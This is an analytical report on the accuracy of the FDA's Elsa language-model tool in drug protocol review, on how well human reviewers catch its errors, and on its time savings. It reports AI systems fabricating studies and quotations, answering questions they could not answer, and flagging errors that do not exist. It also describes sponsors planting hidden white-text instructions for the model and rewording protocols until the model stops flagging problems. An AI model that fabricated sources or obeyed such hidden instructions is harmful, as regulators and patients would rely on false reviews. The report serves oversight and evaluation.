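Retrieval works poorly for an open request to find contradictions, because the request has no subject and so doesn't resemble any particular passage. Comparing every passage with every other is also a lot of work, since a protocol cut into 300 passages has 44,850 pairs (300 × 299 ÷ 2). It is more practical to extract every dose, threshold and visit first, and then compare the values.

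The closest tests use documents other than trial protocols. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the general documents that contradicted themselves and about 30% of those that did not. If 10 of every 100 protocols contained a contradiction, a tool with those rates would find about eight of them and raise about 27 false alarms, so many that reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

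A model trained for one narrow job can do much better. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a checker that compares statements in a report with evidence from the image. It caught 97.7% of the inconsistencies and falsely flagged 0.6% of the consistent items. However, the researchers supplied the relevant evidence with each item, while a protocol checker has to find both conflicting passages itself.

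The model must also identify which passage takes precedence. For one cancer trial in Shin and colleagues' set, GPT-4o described the main endpoints from an outdated version of the statistical plan. The sponsor had since dropped one of those endpoints, and a note at the end of the file recorded the change. Shin and colleagues concede that a human reviewer might also miss the change.

### Guidance and earlier filings

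The model has to find the guidance before it can compare a protocol with it. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with a system that works much as Elsa does with a document library. The team, from the FDA's drug centre and IBM, loaded 711 guidance documents into a retrieval system, put 112 questions to GPT-4 Turbo, and had three clinical experts grade the answers.

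The system cited the right document 89% of the time. About 70% of its answers were fully correct, 17% were incomplete, and 13% contained an error or nothing relevant. Proestel and colleagues judged that this accuracy was probably not good enough for the FDA and suggested using the system to find documents rather than to answer questions about them.

The model did best on yes-or-no questions, where 88% of its answers were fully correct. It did worse when the expected answer was a list or was in a table, and protocols contain many of both. Its answers contained an error or nothing relevant in 27% of the list cases and four of the nine table cases.

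The team traced the causes of the 15 worst answers. In eight cases the search had found the wrong document or section, and in three the software had misread a table in a PDF. Three answers were badly worded, and one was a hallucination. So 11 of the 15 failures happened before the model wrote anything. The researchers chose their models in September 2023. Today's models would write better answers, but they still couldn't use a passage that the search had failed to find.

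Shin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the relevant guidance on its own. The FDA's basic guidance on trial statistics, E9, applies to all 15 trials, but the model listed the FDA version for only 12. It listed guidance on multiple comparisons for two trials but omitted it for others that compared several groups, including one with nine, even though chance results are easiest to mistake for real effects in such trials.

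Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, avoided that problem by giving a retrieval system the guidance (E9 and its addendum) along with one tuberculosis protocol. They asked it to evaluate the protocol's statistical plan, and its comments agreed with their manual review. The result is encouraging, but one protocol is not enough to estimate an error rate.

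They also had the system compare drug labels with FDA requirements and scored the results partly by word overlap with a reference answer. Word overlap is a weak measure of accuracy. For example, if the reference answer is "The primary analysis uses a one-sided test", an answer that says "two-sided" instead still matches six of the seven words in the same order. It would score 0.86 out of 1 on one of their measures despite getting the important fact wrong.

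No public test covers comparing a protocol with its sponsor's earlier filings, which are confidential. Turow notes that the FDA may not use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's, so the comparison must use the right versions of the right company's files.

Drug labels, the approved documents that tell doctors how to use a medicine, are the closest public substitute, and reviewers of generic drugs compare them closely. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which has three FDA scientists among its authors, contains more than 17,000 questions about 700 labels. It tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which one FDA employee had praised. When given a full label and told to cite passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 53% of questions about a single section and 37% of those that required two. The best scores by any model were 56% and 47%.

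Those scores are probably too low. When people checked 19 of the single-section answers, they found that the automated grader had accepted only two-thirds of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. If it made errors at the same rate on all the answers, Claude's score would be about 79% instead of 53%. Nineteen answers are too few to make this correction reliable, but they are a good reason not to conclude that AI gets half of all label questions wrong.

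Comparisons between models and conditions are more reliable, since the same grader marked them all. Scores on single-section questions rose to about 80% when the researchers gave the models only the relevant passages, and fell as labels grew longer. Trial protocols are often longer than drug labels. The researchers tested no Google model, so their results do not cover Gemini, Elsa's newer model.

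FDA scientists got better results on a narrower job. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model*, used a tool called AskFDALabel to classify drugs by whether their labels indicate liver or heart damage. It scored above 90% on F1, a measure that falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. The categories were fixed in advance and the evidence was in known sections of the label, which makes the job much easier than answering an open question about a protocol.

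### Whether the design can answer the question

A protocol can be complete and consistent, follow guidance, and still describe a trial that will not show whether the drug works. Spotting this flaw takes judgement, and the published tests give the weakest evidence on whether language models can do it.

GPT-4o can do some of the reasoning. One of Shin and colleagues' protocols called for single doses of 200, 400 and 800 mg of the antiviral maribavir to measure how much reached the blood. Statisticians check whether exposure rises in proportion to dose by fitting the equation ln(exposure) = α + β × ln(dose), where β = 1 means that doubling the dose doubles the exposure. GPT-4o worked out this equation, which the plan only implied, and described the usual margins for β, which run from 1 + ln(0.8)/ln(r) to 1 + ln(1.25)/ln(r). The ratio of the highest dose to the lowest, r, is 4, so β should lie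 between about 0.84 and 1.16.

The same model also made a mistake that a specialist probably wouldn't. In a melanoma trial, it listed PD-L1, a protein the investigators used to sort patients into groups, as a measure of the drug's effect on the body. Pharmacologists call such effects pharmacodynamics, or PD, and the shared initials seem to have caused the error.

Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o and xAI's Grok grade GPT-4o's evaluations of the statistical plans. The two models gave broadly similar marks for the description of statistical methods. For clinical interpretability, GPT-4o gave its own evaluations 95% and Grok gave them 53%. For the quality of the recommendations, GPT-4o gave 93% and Grok gave 68%. Because the models disagreed so much on the last two measures, those scores are weak evidence of how good the advice was.

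A better test would judge a model against human reviewers' comments. Shin and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 protocols sent to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers made a median of 28 recommendations per protocol and rated almost half of the recommendations high priority. Researchers could give those protocols to a model, then count how many of the high-priority points it raises and how many needless ones it adds.

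The sample should also include bad protocols, because a model that approves everything will look accurate if nearly every protocol in the test is sound. Shin and colleagues drew their sample from a public registry and say that including protocols regulators had sent back for revision would have made the test stronger.

### Reports from FDA staff

The only public accounts of Elsa's accuracy come from interviews. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, spoke to several FDA officials for RAPS two days after the launch. Two senior officials had asked Elsa who ran the agency. It named Robert Califf, the previous commissioner, and listed Stacy Amin, who had left in 2021, as chief counsel. A reviewer was happier with Elsa after uploading test reports, asking about them, comparing the reports with technical standards and checking the answers. The reviewer said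 it "only had two minor mistakes" but did not give the number of questions.

In July 2025, CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries. Three said it made up studies, and staff also said it misrepresented real ones. It gave wrong answers when employees tested it with basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said. Another told CNN, as quoted by Futurism, that the "heightened vigilance" Elsa required wasted a lot of time.

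The FDA and its parent department rejected the report. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reported that Makary told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A spokesperson said CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never tried Elsa's latest version. Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate and got no answer. Someone at the agency conceded that Elsa, like other language models, could "potentially hallucinate". Gizmodo attributes the remark to Makary, and The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* to Walsh.

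The spokesperson may have been right about some of CNN's sources, but Elsa had been out for only seven weeks, and several of them described using it themselves. The good and bad reports are also easy to reconcile. The satisfied reviewer had given Elsa the documents and thought this was why it made few mistakes. A model that answers without a document library can be expected to invent studies, although the coverage of CNN's report does not describe how the employees who reported invented studies were using Elsa. Answering the question about children's drugs requires a complete count, which retrieval handles badly even with a library.

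These accounts rest on a few interviews, which can show that a fault occurs but not how often. The FDA could have answered with a count, but its later reply was about procedure. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), the agency said in May 2026 that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation".

### Which errors a citation exposes

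One kind of error, inconsistency, appears only when someone asks the model the same question more than once. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, asked GPT-4o ten times to list the benefits to participants in a Japanese clinical study. It listed three to eight benefits with ordinary prompts, but the same two every time when given detailed instructions about where to look and how to answer.

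| Error | Example | Does opening the citation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A study that does not exist | Yes, because there is nothing to open |
| Misstated source | A one-sided test reported as two-sided | Yes, if the reader compares the wording closely |
| Outdated knowledge | An endpoint from an old statistical plan | Only if the reader checks the version |
| Omission | A safety test missing from a summary | No, because the missing passage has no citation |
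| Different answers to the same query | Three benefits in one run and eight in another | Only partly: it can expose a false item but not the variation |
| Counting papers without weighing them | 100 papers say a substance is dangerous and three say it is not | No, because all 103 papers may be real |

The last example is Musser's. The 100 papers might all repeat one small study, while the other three report large and careful trials. The conclusion could then be wrong even though every citation was accurate.

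A language model that must cite documents can still hallucinate, so Walsh's claim that Elsa "can't hallucinate" under that condition is too strong. Xiong and colleagues required citations and included questions that the drug label could not answer. On average, the models answered 3.4% of these questions instead of declining, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 23%. Proestel and colleagues found one hallucination in 112 answers from a system that displayed its sources. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models can even invent the quotations they give as evidence.

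Software can catch invented quotations by searching the source for the exact words and rejecting any quotation it does not find. The FDA has not said whether Elsa does this. With such a check, Walsh would be close to right about invented quotations. Hallucinations already seem fairly uncommon when a model is given the right document. But Walsh's claim covers only a small part of what goes wrong, since 14 of the 15 worst answers in the FDA's guidance test had other causes.

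Omission is the most serious of these for protocol review, where the reviewer is often looking for something that should be there and isn't. Xiong and colleagues measured how often search software found the passages needed to answer questions about a single section of a drug label. The best method, which combined keyword and vector search, found 81% of them in its first ten results, compared with 75% for vector search alone. Some misses are harmless because labels repeat information, but a protocol may state a stopping rule only once. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of published studies, reports that AI summaries of drug labels were readable but needed careful checks for missing safety information.

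A checklist makes omissions easier to see. If the system must fill in a line for every organ that the animal studies flagged, a reviewer will notice a blank beside "liver" more easily than a paragraph that leaves the liver out. The reviewer still has to look up each blank item, because "not found" often means that the model missed it. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the models wrongly declined to answer 17% of the questions that required one section and 28% of those that required two. Asking again helps only when the omission is random. If the search ranks the same passage too low each time, both answers will omit it.

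### Protocols written with AI, or for it

FDA officials have told companies to expect AI to read their submissions, and Turow reports that manufacturers are building tools to check documents before filing them. Hogan Lovells advises its clients to use consistent terms, tighten cross-references and make each conclusion easy to trace to the underlying table. Human reviewers would welcome these changes too, so protocols should improve if companies adapt their writing to AI only in these ways.

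Sponsors can also use AI to write the documents, which may change the kinds of errors they contain. *InformGen* (2025) tested AI drafting of consent forms from the protocols of 900 trials. It warns that language models sometimes invent or omit essential details such as a procedure's risks, and it attributes the remaining errors mainly to unclear statements of how long participants stay in the study. *Workflow Topology–Guided Skill Loading for Agentic AI in Clinical Trial Data Pipelines* notes that trial data files prepared by AI for regulators can look plausible but contain invalid calculations.

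Consistency checks may catch fewer of these errors. When several people write a protocol, a wrong dose in one section often conflicts with the right dose in another, which a reviewer can notice. A model that drafts the whole document from one faulty input may repeat the wrong dose in the synopsis, the treatment section and the visit schedule. The sections would then agree, and only a comparison with an outside document, such as the animal study report, would reveal the mistake.

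If the sponsor and the FDA check the protocol with the same model, both checks may miss the same faults. Suppose each check misses 20 faults in every 100. Only about four would get past both checks if the misses were unrelated, but all 20 would if both checks missed the same ones. The second check would then add confidence without catching any more faults. The FDA could reduce this risk by using a different model or by asking questions that sponsors cannot predict.

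Companies also have a commercial reason to tailor their protocols to the tool. A sponsor could put reassuring statements in short, clearly headed passages that match the questions a reviewer is likely to ask, and leave awkward details in the footnotes of a scanned table. A dishonest sponsor could hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. Software can find hidden text quite easily, but it is much harder to detect that a sponsor has reworded a weak protocol until its own model stopped flagging problems, because the result looks like careful editing.

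## Whether human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes

As its main safeguard against Elsa's errors, the FDA promises that experts check each stage of the tool's work. In June 2025, according to RAPS, Walsh also pointed to training, guidance and pop-up reminders to check Elsa's answers, and said that reviewers "know when something's coming up that's not right".

The agency has not published how many statements reviewers check or how many errors they find, so the best evidence on whether this safeguard works comes from other fields, mostly medicine.

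### What checking requires

Reviewers need enough time to check the tool's output. Time spent checking reduces the time the tool saves, so a manager who wants to show savings has a reason to want less checking.

Reviewers also need direct access to the original documents, because the tool will not cite a safety table that the model skipped.

Reviewers need skill because comparing a summary with its source doesn't reveal every error. For example, a summary may repeat the sponsor's description of a rise in liver enzymes as "mild". Only a reviewer who knows that raised enzymes together with raised bilirubin can signal serious liver injury will check the bilirubin results.

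A reviewer who finds an error must also be free to act on it. If accepting a summary takes one click and rejecting it takes a memo to a supervisor who has already read it, many reviewers will accept it. An FDA rule that predates Elsa by decades, 21 CFR 10.70, requires the file on a decision to include significant differences of opinion among staff. The agency has not said whether reviewers also record when they reject Elsa's output.

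### How many errors survive

A simple formula gives the expected number of errors left after checking:

N × e × (1 − c × d)

The tool produces N statements, and a share e of them are wrong. The reviewer checks a share c of the statements, and d is the chance that checking a wrong one exposes the error. If Elsa writes a summary of 400 statements and 2% are wrong, the summary contains eight errors. The table assumes that each check takes two minutes.

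| Share checked | Chance that a check succeeds | Errors left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | None |
| 50% | 80% | 4.8 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90% | 1.5 | 12 hours |
| 100% | 40% | 4.8 | 13 hours 20 minutes |

Carefully checking 90% of the statements removes about 3.3 more errors than carefully checking half of them, but each additional error removed takes more than an hour and a half of extra work. In the last row, a reviewer who checks every statement badly leaves as many errors as one who checks half of them well, and spends twice as long.

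These numbers are illustrative, but 2% is plausible. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences about AI-written medical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases. They considered 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The rate depends heavily on the task, and the FDA scientists who tested answers about guidance documents found errors far more often.

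The formula treats every statement as equally likely to be wrong and every error as equally bad. A good reviewer can do better than it predicts by first checking the deaths, the doses and anything the model took from a table. The formula also treats c and d as independent, although a reviewer with a fixed amount of time can raise one only by lowering the other.

The formula does not count omissions, so the 1.5 errors left after 12 hours of work do not include them. N is the number of statements the tool wrote, so a stopping rule that the summary leaves out is not among the 400 statements a reviewer can check. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records, and they too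 reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

Whether those 12 hours are worth spending depends on how much harm an error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) weighs the effort of a check against the harm from an error that escapes, and the same reasoning works here. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors makes about 56 checks, which take nearly two hours, for each error caught. That time is easily justified to catch a missed case of liver failure, but not a wrong meeting date.

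### Experiments with people checking AI text

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to line-by-line checking. The researchers showed 162 members of the US public facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, and asked whether each was correct. 30% had been made wrong on purpose. One group could consult the full article, another saw three passages selected by a keyword search, and the third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

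| Available to the checker | Seconds per judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | About 41% |

The final column estimates d from the reported averages for accuracy and acceptance, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The estimates range from 80%, as in the worked example, down to 40% in the worst row. People who read an AI explanation were fast and confident, but missed most of the errors.

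Elsa's citations are more like the experiment's passages than its AI explanations, which is encouraging. But the passages came from a separate search, while Elsa cites what it retrieved for its own answer. Participants also did better with the full article than with the AI explanation when an answer drew on several parts of the text, and much of protocol review involves such answers. FDA reviewers should be more careful than the paid volunteers in this experiment, but the volunteers read short articles, and finding something in a 178-page file will take longer than 46 seconds.

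Irons and colleagues told people to check, but people may rarely do so without being told. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded 12 undergraduates as they judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system, and the highest click rate was about 12%. The students had nothing at stake, so their behavior is weak evidence of what toxicologists would do. But *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 scientific peer reviewers, whose job is closer to an FDA reviewer's, and 23 said they do not check references thoroughly.

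Citations can also mislead people who do look at them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw a retrieval system's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

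Physicians who gave up a correct answer when the system was wrong mostly did so when its citations looked good. When they saw no support for the wrong answer in its sources, they kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. The result matters here because the main defence Walsh described is requiring the tool to cite its sources. A reviewer checking a dose has an advantage over these physicians, since the reviewer can settle the matter by reading the protocol, whereas a textbook passage may only seem to fit the patient. That advantage largely disappears on questions of interpretation, such as whether a death was related to the drug.

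*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested how residents edit whole summaries. Ten residents at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital stay, without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

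Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the AI summaries more complete. But in 26% of comparisons they judged the physician's version freer of false statements, against 9.5% for the AI version, with no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight. The lead author told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. The residents could not tell which drafts AI had written, so trust in AI cannot explain the result, though fluent prose might. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors before editing, which the study did not count. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and gave no citations at the time, so its error rate is out of date, but long records and short deadlines are still common.

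Training people to catch AI errors helps less than one would hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors.

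The physicians who got altered advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If all the harm fell on the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the tool. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It suggests that pop-up reminders will not be enough, since they are a much weaker measure than 20 hours of teaching.

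Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software did about as well as guessing at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot. Stanford (2026) reported that AI-written discharge summaries in a pilot at its hospitals were safe and that using the tool was associated with lower burnout scores. Neither study planted errors, so neither measured how many the doctors would have caught. An FDA reviewer also has only the file to work from, without the patient present as in a clinic.

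### What earlier research on automation adds

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, decades before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers both following a machine's wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second failure is more dangerous in protocol review.

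*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, treats both failures as problems of attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their time. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice or training does not cure it. These findings come largely from people who monitor equipment, often in real time, whereas a reviewer can stop and reread a page. But FDA reviewers usually handle several applications with separate deadlines, which is the kind of load the paper describes.

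*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which people became more complacent with highly reliable systems, so in the formula, d may fall as e falls. Suppose a better model halves Elsa's error rate to 1%, but reviewers, who still check half the statements, now catch only 50% of the errors in them instead of 80%. Three errors remain instead of 4.8, which is still an improvement. But reviewers now remove only one error in four, so the safety of the result comes mostly from the model's accuracy rather than from human verification.

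*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on experienced professionals, by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

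In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans did not affect very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The study had only nine readers. Experience helps, though not always enough. These results don't transfer directly to document review, because a radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image and cannot look up the answer. They apply best to a reviewer's judgements about a trial's design, and least to facts the reviewer can look up, such as whether the protocol specifies 50 mg.

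Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations did best where people alone were better than the AI. A diagnostic trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, fits this pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. The FDA cannot hand its decisions to the AI, so the relevant comparison is between reviewers with and without the tool, and these studies favour reviewers who have it.

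### Loss of skill

Checking the tool's output depends on skills that reviewers acquired by doing the work themselves. Athni warns that reviewers who rely on AI to synthesise evidence may engage less with the original data and become worse at spotting errors on their own.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

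This study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Colonoscopy is also a visual search that a doctor repeats many times a week, whereas an FDA reviewer reads far fewer applications. Any loss of skill among reviewers would probably be slower, and it would be much harder to detect because document review has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. New reviewers may never develop the skill in the first place, since someone who has never built a safety analysis from individual case reports may not learn to recognise when a case is missing.

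### Whether several reviewers make up for one

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable and shifting blame for a tool's errors to the officials who failed to catch them. Green wants agencies to show that a tool is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use the tool.

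The FDA's conduct fits part of this argument, since the agency released Elsa without publishing an error rate and cites human verification as the reason to trust the results. But Green wrote mainly about algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer can look up a dose to check it, but a judge has no such way to check a prediction. Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to omissions and matters of judgement, and least to cited facts.

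Walsh answered such worries by saying that the FDA's work passes through "multiple layers of individuals". This is a strong reply if the layers are independent. Suppose a primary reviewer, a secondary reviewer and a team leader each check half the statements with 80% success. Each misses 60% of the errors, so on average the eight errors fall to 1.7 (8 × 0.6³). If the two senior people read only the first reviewer's memo instead of the file, 4.8 errors remain, the same as with one reviewer. Adding more reviewers doesn't help catch an omission if they all start from the same summary.

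If the tool's summary of a dog study leaves out liver damage, a toxicologist will notice only by reading the full study report. Otherwise, the physician checking the protocol has no reason to ask for liver tests, and the division head sees two reviews that agree.

Other institutions with several layers of review have failed in this way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed that court decisions cited in a filing did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeals court later vacated. Peer reviewers for leading conferences have also missed fabricated references in papers.

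The FDA has some protection that those institutions lacked. A wrong efficacy figure in a summary should conflict with the statisticians' own analyses, and other specialists may notice mistakes in their own fields. The layers of review are weakest where only one person reads the source, as may happen with the narratives of individual adverse events. The agency could find out how independent the layers are by recording which original documents each person opened, but it has not said whether it does.

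### Ways to make checking work

One option is for reviewers to read the protocol and write down its problems before they see the AI tool's list. This preserves their skill and gives them an independent opinion to defend, but it saves no reading time. It also does not fully prevent them from adopting the tool's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before they saw an AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they gave up a wrong judgement for the AI's correct one. Time pressure did not make them give up correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

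An AI used as a second reader can find many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions, so omissions were the hardest to find. Litvak did not count false alarms.

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of planted errors when it read one document at a time and 2.8% when it read a large batch. With large batches it also reported errors that were not there, including a "telepathic squirrel". An agency that uses AI as a second reader should therefore give it one document at a time and use software to confirm that each passage it reports is in the document.

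The FDA could reserve the human-first method for the parts where an error would do most harm, such as the starting dose, the stopping rules and the deaths, and make the rest easier to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But a green light on a wrong answer could have the opposite effect, much as a convincing citation did for the dermatologists.

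In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work with a redesigned interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Asking reviewers whether a new feature helps is therefore a poor way to test it.

Planting errors is a better way to test whether reviewers catch Elsa's mistakes. A supervisor inserts known errors into some of its summaries, counts how many the reviewers find, and removes the rest before anyone relies on the text. This directly measures c × d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. It may also keep reviewers alert, since people watch an unreliable system more closely. The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers find 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, including deletions, or reviewers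 will learn to find only the planted ones.

Random audits measure how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work. If reviewed summaries of 400 statements still contain 4.8 errors on average, an auditor who checks 60 random statements in one summary has only about an even chance of finding an error. Checking 60 statements in each of 20 summaries would take 40 hours and turn up about 14 errors if the auditor missed none, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

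Reviewing only the cases an AI flags would cost less than continuing ordinary reviews as well, but it would miss more errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-aid payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target if only flagged cases were reviewed, and 25 reached it if ordinary reviews also continued, since those could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged.

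To catch omissions, the auditor has to sample random pages of the sponsor's file, rather than the summary, and check whether Elsa left out anything important. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that does part of this by matching key facts in a deposition to statements in its summary, which can make unmatched facts easier to notice. If a language model also lists the key facts, it may leave out the same facts the summary does, so someone still has to read the pages.

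## How much review time AI can save

The FDA's public claims about how much time Elsa saves do not mention the time reviewers spend checking its output. Most of these claims are about staff time, which can fall without any drug reaching patients sooner.

### What officials have claimed

When the FDA launched Elsa, Makary said in a video that one scientific reviewer had told him a job that used to take "two to three days" now took six minutes. In the remarks Al-Faruque quotes, Makary did not name the job or say how often the reviewer did it. Assuming eight-hour days, the claim implies a speedup of 160 to 240 times.

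Officials told a conference in May 2026 that staff had spent about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, regulatory histories and submissions, and that AI was dramatically reducing this burden, according to Turow. Turow also reports that the agency wants AI to produce in minutes some analyses that would once have taken weeks or months, or that nobody would have done. The analyses that nobody would have done may improve a review, but they don't save time.

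The FDA does not appear to have published measurements supporting either figure. The first comes from one unnamed person's account. The second came without a survey, time records or a sample size, and it may describe staff in general rather than drug reviewers. Neither figure came with an error count. Officials at the conference gave an accuracy figure of 98%, but it was for redacting documents that the public had requested.

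The estimate of one half is still believable, since reviewers have had to search separate systems one at a time. But gathering information usually involves some reading, which is how reviewers learn what is in a file. If Elsa removes that reading too, some of the time saved will be time that reviewers would have spent on the review itself.

### The speed-up formula

If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the new total time, as a share of the old one, is:

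(1 − p) + p/s

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The first term is the work that AI doesn't speed up, which limits the saving however fast the tool is. If half the work is gathering information and AI makes that half ten times faster, the total is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so staff time falls by 45%.

| Share of work sped up (p) | Speed-up (s) | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 200 times | 4% |
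| 50% | 2 times | 25% |
| 50% | 3 times | 33% |
| 50% | 10 times | 45% |
| 50% | 200 times | Just under 50% |

The first row shows that the speedup in Makary's example might save little of the total review time. If the job took two and a half days of a review that takes one person 60 working days, Elsa could do it 200 times faster and save only 4% of that person's time.

Checking the output lowers s. In the earlier 400-statement example, checking half of the statements took 6 hours 40 minutes. If Elsa wrote that summary in six minutes and replaced 20 hours of work, the job would be about three times faster with checking included, rather than 200 times faster. If all information gathering sped up by that much, staff time would fall by a third. That would still be a large saving, so the FDA can make a good case for the tool without the six-minute figure.

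### Why the decision date may not move

AI can greatly reduce the staff hours spent on an application without changing the date of the decision. Staff hours are the time people spend working on the application. Calendar time runs from the day the FDA receives it to the day it decides, including days when nobody is working on it.

Specialists review an application in parallel, so speeding up one review may not speed up the decision. If the toxicologist finishes in four months instead of seven but the physician still needs nine, the decision comes no sooner. Sponsors also need time to answer questions. A reviewer may spot a missing analysis within minutes, but the sponsor may take weeks to run it.

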